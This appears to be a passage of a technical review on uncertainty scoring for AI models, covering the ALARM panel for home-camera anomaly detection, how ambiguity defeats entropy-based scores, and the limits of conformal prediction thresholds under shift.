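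### How ALARM scores a clip

ALARM, released in December 2025, uses a panel of this kind for home-camera clips. Zhang and colleagues later published it in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science*. Its five members were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of GPT-4o (full and mini) and two of Gemini 1.5 (Pro and Flash), all from 2024 and long since superseded. Each model works through three steps:

1. Description: it writes down what the clip shows.
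2. Analysis: it reasons from its description and gives a first verdict, normal or anomalous.
3. Reflection: it reads a list of expert rules, such as one that children outside without supervision are an anomaly, and keeps or changes its verdict.

The answer is the majority verdict among the final five. This takes 15 model calls per clip, and the software computes an uncertainty score for each step.

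For the descriptions, it turns each text into a vector and calculates how similar the vectors are for each of the ten pairs of models. From training clips, it has learned a few typical patterns of these ten similarities. The score is the squared distance between the new clip's similarities, w, and the closest combination of the learned patterns, V:

S_data = min over β of ‖w − βVᵀ‖²

This score measures how unusual the pattern of agreement between the models is, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a measure of inconsistency. If a confusing clip cuts all ten similarities to half their typical values, the typical pattern scaled by half still fits them well, so the score can stay close to zero.

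The analysis score, S_task, applies the same method to the models' reasoning. It takes the average distance after sorting by first verdict and subtracts the distance without sorting. This is meant to remove the variation from different descriptions and keep only what the analysis adds.

The reflection score, S_ref, is the average estimated probability, across the five models, that a model will change its first verdict after reading the rules. A simple classifier makes these estimates. It learns from whether verdicts changed, not whether the changes were right.

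The total is a weighted sum:

S = α₁S_data + α₂S_task + α₃S_ref

The team tried weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, and kept those with the highest accuracy on labelled training clips. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, for example, a clip with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 would get a total of 0.62. ALARM then rejects the 5% of clips with the highest totals and leaves them to a person. One clip scored above 0.5 because some models focused on somebody unlocking a door and others on an interaction with a child.

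### Where the improvement comes from

The table shows the main results on SmartHome-Bench. The last column covers the 91 clips that its annotators could not settle.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Accuracy on the 91 ambiguous clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest prompt | 65.0% | 51.8% | 43.7% |
| Earlier three-step method | 76.6% | 81.2% | 61.5% |
| ALARM's chain, random 5% rejected | 81.6% | 86.4% | 61.8% |
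| ALARM's chain, 5% rejected by LAC | 83.5% | 89.7% | 67.9% |
| ALARM | 84.3% | 90.4% | 71.2% |

LAC is a rival uncertainty score from conformal prediction, a family of methods for setting thresholds with statistical guarantees.

Zhang and colleagues highlight a gain of 7.75 points over the earlier three-step method, but most of it has nothing to do with uncertainty. Rejecting clips at random can't raise expected accuracy, yet the result with random rejection is already 5.0 points above the earlier method.

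Majority voting almost certainly explains the jump. Zhao and colleagues' results for each model confirm that 76.6% is the average of five models working alone. The team also tried a plain vote of the best three models, without rejecting anything. It reached 81.63%, practically the same as ALARM's chain with random rejection (81.62%). The best single model reached 79.05%, so voting added about 2.6 points over using that model alone.

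The uncertainty score added the remaining 2.7 points, a large share of the possible gain. If the vote is right on 81.6% of all clips, rejecting 5% of them can raise accuracy to at most 81.6/0.95 = 85.9%. Reaching 84.3% implies that the vote was wrong on about 70% of the rejected clips, compared with the 18% expected from random rejection. However, ALARM's lead over LAC is only 0.8 points, or about nine clips if the whole benchmark counted.

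These accuracies cover only the clips that ALARM kept. It kept 95% of the clips and judged 84.3% of those correctly, which is 80.1% of all clips, slightly fewer than the vote would get right with no rejection. The system as a whole improves only if the person who receives the other 5% does better on them than the models did.

On the ambiguous clips, voting added almost nothing to accuracy, and the uncertainty score added 9.4 points. But the benchmark labels all 91 of these clips abnormal, so the gain only means that ALARM flagged a larger share of the clips it kept. For that share to rise from 61.8% to 71.2%, ALARM would have to reject at least 12 of the 91, nearly all of them clips that voting had classified as normal. If the benchmark had labelled all 91 normal, the same rejections would have lowered accuracy from 38% to 29%.

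The sample is also small. The team held out a fifth of the data for testing, which would include about 18 ambiguous clips, so the whole gain amounts to about two clips unless the team pooled several splits. More encouragingly, as the team raised the rejection rate, ALARM rejected a larger share of the ambiguous clips than of the clearly normal or abnormal ones, so its score seems to reflect some of what made people hesitate.

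The three-model vote was right on 91.2% of the 781 clips where the models were unanimous, but on only 64.0% of the 422 clips where they disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, and detecting it takes no extra work once the models have voted. However, correlated errors limited the benefit of voting. All three models were wrong together on about 69 clips. If their errors had been independent, the same individual accuracies would have produced about 12 such clips and a vote that was right 88% of the time.

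Going from two models to three raised ALARM's accuracy by 6 to 8 points at every rejection rate, while a fourth and fifth added little. Zhang and colleagues conclude that three models capture most of the information about uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that two models have no majority when they disagree. Two models also give only one similarity per clip, and because the formula for S_data can always match a single similarity exactly, S_data is always zero.

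The team ran a second test on 432 photos of wounds in seven categories, such as burns and cuts, with a slightly newer set of models. Accuracy was 79.7% for the chain without uncertainty scores, 88.5% with random rejection and 91.7% with ALARM. Again, most of the gain didn't depend on the uncertainty score, which added 3.2 points, or about three photos in a test set of 86. Accuracy kept rising as the panel grew from two models to five. However, the first two models were small and the stronger ones joined later, so the test can't separate the effect of the number of models from that of their quality.

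Newer models would probably get more clips right, but a panel of them might gain less from voting if more accurate models make more similar errors, as they did in Kim and colleagues' data.

### The same rules for every home

Zhang and colleagues set out to handle events that are anomalous in one household and normal in another. But the reflection step gives the models the same expert rules for every home. The models get no information about who lives in the house, when they work or what they want to hear about, so ALARM doesn't take the household into account.

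In the earlier example of 100 homes with identical clips, ALARM would give all 100 the same verdict and score, so a threshold would reject either all of them or none. Choosing models with more varied training wouldn't help, because no model's input contains the fact that separates the homes.

ALARM could still use such a fact if someone added it to the expert rules. Each model would then read a line such as "the owner works nights" before giving its final verdict. The current SmartHome-Bench cannot test this, because its clips come from YouTube and have no household records.

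## Why do uncertainty scores fail when a question has more than one defensible answer?

Suppose 100 homes again produce identical clips of the back door at 2 a.m., but this time 50 families would call the event normal and 50 would call it anomalous. One model gives "normal" a probability of 50%, which exactly matches the split among families. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two answers. Another model gives "normal" a probability of 99.9%. Its entropy is almost zero, so it looks far more reliable, although it is wrong in half the homes.

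Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use a standard equation to show what a score ought to measure:

cross-entropy(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

Here p\* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's. The entropy of the true distribution, H(p\*), is the aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures the gap between the two distributions and is treated as the epistemic uncertainty. It is 0 for the first model and 2.76 nats for the second. Semantic entropy estimates H(p), the entropy of the model's distribution, which is not a term in the equation.

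### One label per clip cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance

Nobody knows p\* for a real clip. A labelled data set usually contains one verdict per clip, and a single verdict of "normal" is consistent with a true probability of either 50% or 90%.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses coins to explain the difficulty. A model may predict heads with 50% probability because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish between two coins with opposite biases, and it is calibrated in both cases.

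A model can learn the same score from two sets of 100 clips for different reasons. The first set shows adults only from behind, and half of all families would call each clip normal. The second shows adults at a lock, 50 with a key and 50 with a screwdriver. Every family would call the clips with a key normal and those with a screwdriver anomalous, but the model can't tell the two objects apart in infrared. If one family labels each clip, both sets end up with about 50 "normal" labels, and the model learns to give every clip a 50% chance of being normal.

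Labels from a second family would show the difference, because the two families would agree on about half the clips in the first set and all of them in the second.

Johnson and colleagues use this by training a model to predict two people's labels, and letting it see the first label while it predicts the second. If the model already knows the true probabilities, seeing the first label doesn't help. The measure of how much it helps is

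V = p(y) × [p(second label is y | first label is y) − p(y)]

For the label "normal", V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 in the first set and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 in the second. They prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs, V equals the variance of the true probability around the model's estimate. In the second set, the true probability is always 0 or 1, so it is 0.5 away from the estimate and the variance is 0.5² = 0.25.

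The two labels must be independent. If the same family labelled a clip twice, its labels would also match in the first set, and the method would misclassify missing household facts as a gap in the model's knowledge.

Changing the training objective without collecting more labels doesn't help. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained to predict pairs of answers, but with only one real answer per input, can estimate total uncertainty but can't separate its own lack of knowledge from real variation in the answers. Ensembles appear to get around this by making assumptions about the data. Johnson and colleagues show that when those assumptions are wrong, all the models in an ensemble can converge on the same wrong probabilities, which makes the estimated uncertainty low.

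Some image data sets already have repeated labels. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes training data in which ten people answered each question about a picture and marked whether they were confident. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the guarantee from pairs to k labels per input. The data required grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power k. That factor is 4 for two labels and two possible answers, such as normal or anomalous, but 100,000 for five labels and ten possible answers.

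A handful of labels gives only a rough picture of how people's answers divide. If 80% of families would call a clip normal, all five in a sample will say so about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) measured this kind of error using simulated cases, such as loan reviews, whose exact probabilities could be calculated. With few labels per case, an estimator could fit the labels well and still be far from the true probabilities. Examples with one outcome each were also unreliable. On simulated peer reviews, 50 such examples raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence from the true probabilities from 0.20 to 0.41 nats, but lowered that of another model, Jev, from 0.25 to 0.20.

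Language models see some questions many times in training with different answers, which amounts to repeated labelling. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) tested this with artificial questions, some with a fixed random answer and others with a new random answer each time they appeared. When the prompt supplied an answer, the trained model copied it for the fixed questions and ignored it for the others. However, each question carried a marker for its type, so the test doesn't show that a model can recognise the type unaided.

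### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

The usual scores did well on the benchmarks in earlier sections, and Tomov and colleagues prove why. If only one answer is right, H(p\*) is zero and the divergence reduces to −ln p(right answer). The model's distribution then limits how far off the model can be.

The first theorem shows that when a question has one right answer, high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If a model's entropy over two answers is at least 0.61 nats, neither answer can have a probability above 70%. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most 70%, so the divergence, which measures epistemic uncertainty, must be at least −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36.

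The second theorem, on low entropy, gives only a probable result, because a model can be confidently wrong. But a low average loss limits how often this can happen. If a model assigns 95% probability to a wrong answer, its loss on that question is at least −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. A model with an average loss of 0.2 can therefore make this mistake on at most 0.2/3.0 ≈ 6.7% of all questions. If it is this confident on 80% of questions, at least 91.7% of its confident answers must be right.

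Both results also hold for ensembles. Disagreement among members is one part of the total entropy, so it can be large only when the total is large, and then the first theorem applies. If each member is accurate, its own entropy is near zero, so disagreement accounts for almost all of the total.

These limits disappear when a question has more than one defensible answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the model's distribution can then recover the epistemic uncertainty. For any model distribution over K answers, the true distribution might match it exactly, giving a divergence of 0. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence would be at least ln K. The function gives the same score in both cases because its input is the same.

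Ensemble disagreement fails in a similar way. If families split evenly on a question, two models that assign full probability to opposite verdicts disagree as much as possible, but their average matches the split exactly.

These proofs allow for any possible truth, including ones that real models seldom face. They show that a link between score and error is no longer guaranteed, but one could still exist in practice.

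### From 0.91 to 0.55

To find out, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, two sets of questions with several answers, and counted how often English Wikipedia states each answer. For a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat (35%), 32 for fuel (36%) and 25 for oxygen (29%). Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

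The table shows how well each method ranked questions by the true divergence, on the same scale as AUROC. The first two rows are for the base version of Gemma 3 12B, and the third combines it with a Llama and a Qwen model.

| Method | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Neural-network probe on hidden states | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

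The post-trained version of Gemma did worse from the start, with semantic entropy at 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.53 on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the uncertainty scores were higher where the model was closer to the truth, when they should have been lower.

The results depend on treating Wikipedia's frequencies as the truth. A model that always answers "heat" is never wrong about the fire triangle, but this test counts it as highly uncertain because it never answers "fuel" or "oxygen". The table therefore doesn't show that entropy fails to detect wrong answers. The divergence matters more for the back-door clip, where a model that always answers "normal" is wrong in half the homes.

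### Two opposite failures

A second study, *Why Don't You Know?* by Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), measured wrong answers directly. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a key detail, so only a request for clarification counts as right.

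They tested 16 uncertainty methods on GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models. The scores below measure how much accuracy improves when the software rejects the most uncertain answers. A score of 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 is perfect. The last column combines the vague and single-answer questions.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions |
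|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The similar drops in the last two columns have opposite causes. Having several right answers inflates the uncertainty scores. If a question has N equally good answers, a model that has learned them all gives each a probability of 1/N, and the negative log-likelihood of whichever one it outputs is ln N. This is 0.69 for the two factions and 2.30 for a question with ten good answers, such as naming a desert animal. A threshold would then reject correct answers because the probability is split among so many of them.

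When a question was vague, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one reading and answered as if it were the only one, so repeated answers agreed and uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A threshold that rejects answers with high uncertainty scores would let these answers through.

One camera can produce both failures. When asked to describe the back-door clip, a model may give a different true description each time, which raises its semantic entropy. When asked whether the event is normal, the same model may answer every time as if the adult lives there, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems, because a stricter one rejects more good descriptions and a looser one accepts more unfounded verdicts.

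Asking a model to list all the valid answers at once may reduce the inflation. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that entropy and consistency remained good indicators of uncertainty when the researchers who compiled MAQA did this. This makes sense, because a model that knows all three parts of the fire triangle will give the same list each time. Asking for a list wouldn't help with the verdict on the clip, where only one answer is right for each family.

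### Clarifying the 2 a.m. clip

An older method handles vague questions by varying the missing detail. Hou, Liu and colleagues first proposed it in 2023, in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (published 2024). One language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might specify that the country is the US. A second model answers the question once with each clarification added, and the method averages the resulting distributions.

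The entropy of the average then splits into two parts, as it does for an ensemble of models, but with their roles reversed. In an ensemble, disagreement between models suggests a lack of knowledge. Here the model stays the same and only the clarification of the question changes, so disagreement between its answers suggests that the question is ambiguous. The uncertainty that remains after clarification is roughly the model's own.

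For the home camera, the clarifications could be "someone here works nights" and "everyone here is in bed by midnight". The table shows the results of applying them to one clip from each of the two sets described earlier, with entropies in nats.

| Clip | "Normal" if someone works nights | "Normal" if all are in bed | Total | Disagreement | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult seen from behind | 95% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
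| Adult with a key or a screwdriver | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Both clips have the same total uncertainty, but splitting it shows that household facts would help with the first, while the second needs a sharper picture or a better model. The split needs no extra labels because the clarifications add outside knowledge about how homes differ.

The result therefore depends heavily on the clarifications. If nine out of ten of the model's clarifications describe night workers, the disagreement for the first clip falls from 0.49 to 0.21. On 200 AmbigQA questions, Hou and colleagues' method detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 0.90 when it used the ones people had written for the data set. Semantic entropy reached 0.55.

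### Counting readings instead of answers

Hou and colleagues' method measures ambiguity by its effect on the answers, which also depend on what the model knows. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue for leaving the answers out. They identify three cases:

- If each reading of a question leads to its own answer, the spread of the answers equals the spread of the readings, so generating answers adds nothing.
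- If the model gives the same answer for every reading because it lacks knowledge, the ambiguity disappears from the score.
- If two clarifications mean the same thing but the model answers them differently, the score shows ambiguity that isn't there.

One method prompts a model for clarifications of a question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Optionally, the model also estimates how likely each reading is.

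With that extra step, the method detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.63 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.61 for the best answer-based method. It also generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens, which is the more impressive result because an AUROC of 0.63 is still weak. On AmbigQA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, clarification ensembling did about as well (0.72 for both).

The clip illustrates the second case. A post-trained model might answer "normal" even after reading that everyone is in bed by midnight. Its answers would then all agree, whereas two equally likely readings would have an entropy of 0.69.

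But without the answers, this method can't show whether an ambiguity affects the verdict. A clip of an empty driveway has many readings, because the owner may be at work, on holiday or asleep, but the verdict is "normal" in all of them. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat such an input as ambiguous. They argue that the difference between readings may matter later in a conversation, but a camera that only decides whether to send an alert has no later conversation. The company needs to know which readings would change the verdict, so it still needs answers from a model that takes the clarifications into account.

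The method is also meant only for vague inputs. Nahum and colleagues explicitly exclude clear questions with several right answers, so the method does not correct inflated scores for those questions.

### Adding ambiguity to error prediction

Staliūnaitė and colleagues keep the existing uncertainty scores but interpret them differently for ambiguous questions. They train one classifier to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous, and two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. The combined prediction is

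predicted error = (1 − a) × prediction for clear questions + a × prediction for ambiguous questions

In a second version, a single error predictor makes the estimate, and the software adjusts it according to a.

For Qwen3-14B, the first version raised semantic entropy's score on AmbigQA from 0.42 to 0.51, on the same scale from random to perfect rejection that Goloburda and colleagues used. When the predictors could use six uncertainty measures together, the score rose only from 0.56 to 0.57. The team chose its settings on the same questions it used for the final results, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

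Ambiguity may not explain all of the improvement. On TriviaQA, the classifier's ambiguity estimate raised semantic entropy's score from 0.64 to 0.76, but the data set's own ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.67. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label, but the estimate may also carry other information about whether the answer is wrong.

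One of their examples shows why a camera company couldn't adopt the trained predictors as they are. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers: 256 in total, or 21 before the game stops getting harder. Semantic entropy alone gave a 73.8% predicted chance of error, and adding the ambiguity estimate cut it to almost zero. That is reasonable when either number counts as right. For the back-door clip, ambiguity should make the software more cautious, because "normal" is right for some families and wrong for others. The predictors could learn this, but only from clips that the families had labelled.

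Ambiguity can also be visible in the model's hidden states before it answers. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on pairs of medical questions, one clear and one that a language model had made vague. A vague question might be whether someone can take ibuprofen for pain, with no details about the person or the symptoms. The probe separated the vague questions from the clear ones much better than existing uncertainty scores. However, rewriting a question changes its wording as well as its ambiguity, so the probe may have learned to recognise the wording. That would not help with a camera company's question, whose wording stays the same.

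### What holds for images

Most of this evidence comes from text. The experiments by Tomov, Goloburda, Hou, Staliūnaitė and their colleagues used no pictures, nor did the medical probe. Johnson and colleagues tested their pair method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photos each labelled by many people, and it estimated uncertainty more accurately than existing methods. But that test used an image classifier, not a model that answers in text.

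Nahum and colleagues included one benchmark of ambiguous questions about images. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the spread of readings detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the better of two answer-based methods. With Llama 3.2 90B, both approaches scored 0.63.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of text and images. Five people read a photo's caption and judged whether a statement about the scene was true, false or undetermined. They later judged the same statement from the photo itself. The team repeated this for 225 captions and photos, and gave the same tasks to 13 vision-language models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters.

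Seeing the photo increased disagreement for 85 of the statements and reduced it for 63, because a photo supplies missing details but also gives people more to interpret. The median correlation between the models' entropy and people's uncertainty was only 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photos. Each item had only five human labels, which makes the measure of human uncertainty noisy, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher. The models were also less accurate on photos, where the best of them matched the majority of people 62% of the time, compared with 91% for captions.

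People were often sure of their answers even when others disagreed. When they split three to two over a photo, their average confidence was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous. If families respond similarly, a camera company would have to find ambiguous clips by showing the same clip to several families, rather than by asking one family how sure it is.

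## Does a threshold set in one place hold in another?

If the camera company showed each clip to several families, it would collect labels as well as a measure of disagreement. It could use the labels to set the threshold for treating a clip as unsettled. Conformal prediction does this and guarantees how often the result will include the right answer. But the guarantee holds only on average, over cases like the labelled ones, so it can fail in a particular home, at night or after a change of settings.

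### From a score to a set of answers

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when, according to the model, answer y fits input x badly.
2. Compute the score of the right answer for each of n labelled examples that the model did not see in training. These examples are the calibration set.
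3. Choose a tolerable error rate, α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which is roughly the 1 − α quantile.
4. For a new input, return every answer with a score of at most q.

One common score is LAC, named after the "least ambiguous set-valued classifier". It is one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer:

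s(x, y) = 1 − p(y)

Suppose the company has 19 labelled clips and accepts an error rate of 10%. The threshold is then the 18th-lowest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. The model gets 16 of the clips right. On the other three, it gives the right label probabilities of 45%, 30% and 10%, which produce the three highest scores (0.55, 0.70 and 0.90). The 18th-lowest score is therefore 0.70, so for a new clip the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 30%.

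| New clip | Probability of "normal" | Score of "normal" | Score of "anomalous" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty driveway | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | normal |
| Resident letting a dog out | 73% | 0.27 | 0.73 | normal |
| Adult seen from behind | 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | normal, anomalous |
| Person climbing through a window | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | anomalous |

The set with both labels marks an unsettled case. The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new clip comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any position when all 20 scores are sorted. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set includes the correct label. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets.

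With a 90% coverage guarantee, fewer than 90% of single-label answers may be right. A set with both labels always includes the right one, so all the errors fall on the other clips. If 30% of clips get both labels and coverage is exactly 90%, the error rate among the rest is 10/70, or about 14%.

With two labels, LAC also can't give any clip both labels when the model is more accurate than the target. If the model is right on 95% of the clips, the threshold falls below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.40, a clip with a 55/45 split gets neither label. For any clip to get both, the company would have to choose an error rate below the model's own.

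Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a different score, which adds up the probabilities of all the labels that are at least as likely as y:

s(x, y) = Σ p(y′), summed over all y′ with p(y′) ≥ p(y)

If a model gives four options 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, their APS scores are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that LAC gives the smallest sets on average but tends to include the right answer too seldom for hard groups and too often for easy ones. APS is meant to even this out. In its simple form, however, it is a poor choice for two labels, because the less likely one always scores 1. The three errors in the example would each score 1, the threshold would be 1, and every clip would get both labels. (Zhang and colleagues used LAC and APS only as rival uncertainty scores in their tests of ALARM.)

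### Eighteen models on six sets of questions

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, applied these methods to 18 vision-language models. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions about images, covering school science, mathematics, medicine and university subjects. They calibrated on half of each set and tested on the other half, with a target of 90%. The table gives averages over the six sets. Questions had at most five, six or ten options, depending on the set.

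| Model | Accuracy | Options in the set, LAC | Options in the set, APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 1B | 40.0% | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 56.8% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.3% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 43.0% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 55.5% | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Set sizes varied greatly between subjects. With LAC, InternVL3 8B averaged 1.0 options per set on school science and 6.8 on MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with up to ten options. Sets that large satisfy the guarantee but are little help to anyone who needs an answer.

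Azad and colleagues conclude that more accurate models also estimate their own uncertainty better, but smaller prediction sets are limited evidence for this. A model that is right 90% of the time can meet a 90% target with one answer per question, so sets shrink as accuracy rises even if the model is no better at identifying its errors. The effect of scale also depends on the score used to build the sets. With APS, the larger Qwen model had slightly bigger sets than the smaller one, partly because its sets included the right answer 95% of the time, well above the target.

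Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not provide token probabilities, so the team asked them to write a likelihood for each option. The team checked this proxy on GPT-4o mini, which provides both. The correlation between the written likelihoods and the token probabilities averaged only 0.29, and on MMMU-Pro it was 0.04.

Azad and colleagues say the proxy lacks the formal guarantees of real probabilities. But the rank argument holds for any score, including a stated one, as long as the company uses the same score for calibration and new clips, though a poor proxy makes the sets larger.

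### Ninety per cent on average

The guarantee covers the average clip, which can hide a bad result in one context. Suppose 90% of a company's clips come from the daytime and 10% from the night. If the sets include the right label for 94% of the day clips and 54% of the night clips, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%

In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of prediction sets that include the right answer, not the share of questions a system answers. The software meets its target overall, although at night it is right only slightly more than half the time.

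Missed incidents lower coverage even less when incidents are rare. If one clip in 1,000 shows a real incident, software that returns only "normal" for every clip has 99.9% coverage but misses every incident.

Contextual anomalies cause the same problem. Say the company labels 1,000 clips, of which 900 are easy and 100 show the back door at 2 a.m. The model gets all the easy ones right with 99% confidence. It gives "normal" a probability of 95% on every door clip, but 30 of the families call theirs anomalous. Only 30 of the 1,000 correct labels have a high score, so the threshold is 0.05 and every door clip gets the single label "normal". Overall coverage is 97%, but coverage on the door clips is 70%.

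Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each clip separately. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee this and still give informative answers. A method that predicts numbers would need intervals that are infinitely long on average. A method with two labels would have to include each label in its set at least 90% of the time, whatever the clip showed.

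The reason is that almost no exact input occurs twice. Suppose a combination of coat, door and light is so rare that the calibration set contains no example of it. The calibration data would look the same whether the right label for such clips was "normal" or "anomalous". A method that guarantees 90% under every possible data distribution therefore has to allow for both labels, and the same is true for every other clip.

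*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a method whose guarantee holds for every data distribution is uninformative for all of them, including simple ones. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a similar limit by treating prediction sets as statistical tests.

### Separate thresholds need separate labels

However, the company can get a guarantee for each group by sorting its labelled clips into groups, such as day and night, and computing a threshold for each. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) proves this by applying the rank argument within one group.

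A separate threshold would work well for the 100 door clips. Their 91st score is 0.95, so every door clip would get both labels. The model would be just as overconfident as before, but the families' labels would have revealed this. These sets of labels still wouldn't show which 30 families want an alert.

Each group needs its own labels. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) gives the minimum per group as 1/α, rounded up, minus one, which is 9 labels for a 90% target and 19 for 95%. With only 8 labels and a 90% target, the threshold would have to be the ninth score, but there are only eight. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes the standard solution of setting the threshold to infinity and returning every possible label.

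A threshold set with the minimum number of labels can still be unreliable, because the 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. With nine labels, the threshold is the highest score, and there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that the true coverage is below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 labels, which usually keep coverage between 88% and 92%. A family that labelled one clip a day would reach nine in just over a week and 1,000 in almost three years.

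Even nine labels can be hard to collect when an event is rare. At the rates in the earlier example, a shift worker's family would record nine 2 a.m. door openings in about 90 nights. A family without a shift worker would need about 9,000 nights, or 25 years, even though a 2 a.m. opening is more likely to matter in their home. Setting a separate threshold for real incidents is similarly hard. At one incident per 1,000 clips, the company would have to review about 9,000 clips to find nine.

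Pooling similar homes gathers labels faster, but the guarantee then holds only on average across the pool. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that finer groups each have fewer labels, which makes their thresholds unstable. The company also has to know which group a home belongs to, and the clips may not show that.

### Moving the threshold

A company might avoid the cost of new labels by setting its thresholds on existing footage and using them in every new home. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested this kind of reuse on CLIP, the caption-matching model mentioned earlier, and two related models. They set thresholds on ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories and applied them to sketches of the same things.

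With APS and a 90% target, average coverage on the sketches was still about 86%. But coverage in the worst category was zero, meaning the right label was never in the set. Small samples alone don't explain the low coverage, because it was below 70% in 10% to 12% of the categories, and a method with true coverage of 90% would have had almost none that low.

| Thresholds for CLIP | Average coverage | Worst category | Average set size |
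|---|---|---|---|
| One, from photographs | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| One per category, from photographs | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| One per category, from sketches | 91% | 75% | 39 |

Using the photographs to set a separate threshold for each category didn't help, because the categories that were hard as photographs were mostly not the ones that were hard as sketches. Sharma and Dutta also couldn't use the models' accuracy or confidence on photographs to predict which categories would fail. Raising the coverage target didn't solve the problem either. With a target of 99.9%, the worst category reached only 31%, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels.

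Recalibrating on labelled sketches helped, but it took many labels. With 15 labels per category, or 15,000 in total, coverage in the worst category was about 53%. With five or fewer per category, the thresholds were infinite. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones, but about the same share of categories had coverage below 70%.

A home camera has two labels instead of 1,000, so it needs far fewer examples to recalibrate. But a company that checks only overall coverage after installing cameras in a new type of home could still miss a complete failure on one type of event.

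Azad and colleagues also moved APS thresholds between their six sets of questions. Average coverage fell only slightly, from 93.5% with a threshold from the same set to 92.8% with one from another. However, thresholds from MMMU-Pro covered only 83% of the right answers in two of the other sets. Average coverage also started high enough to fall by three points and still meet the target.

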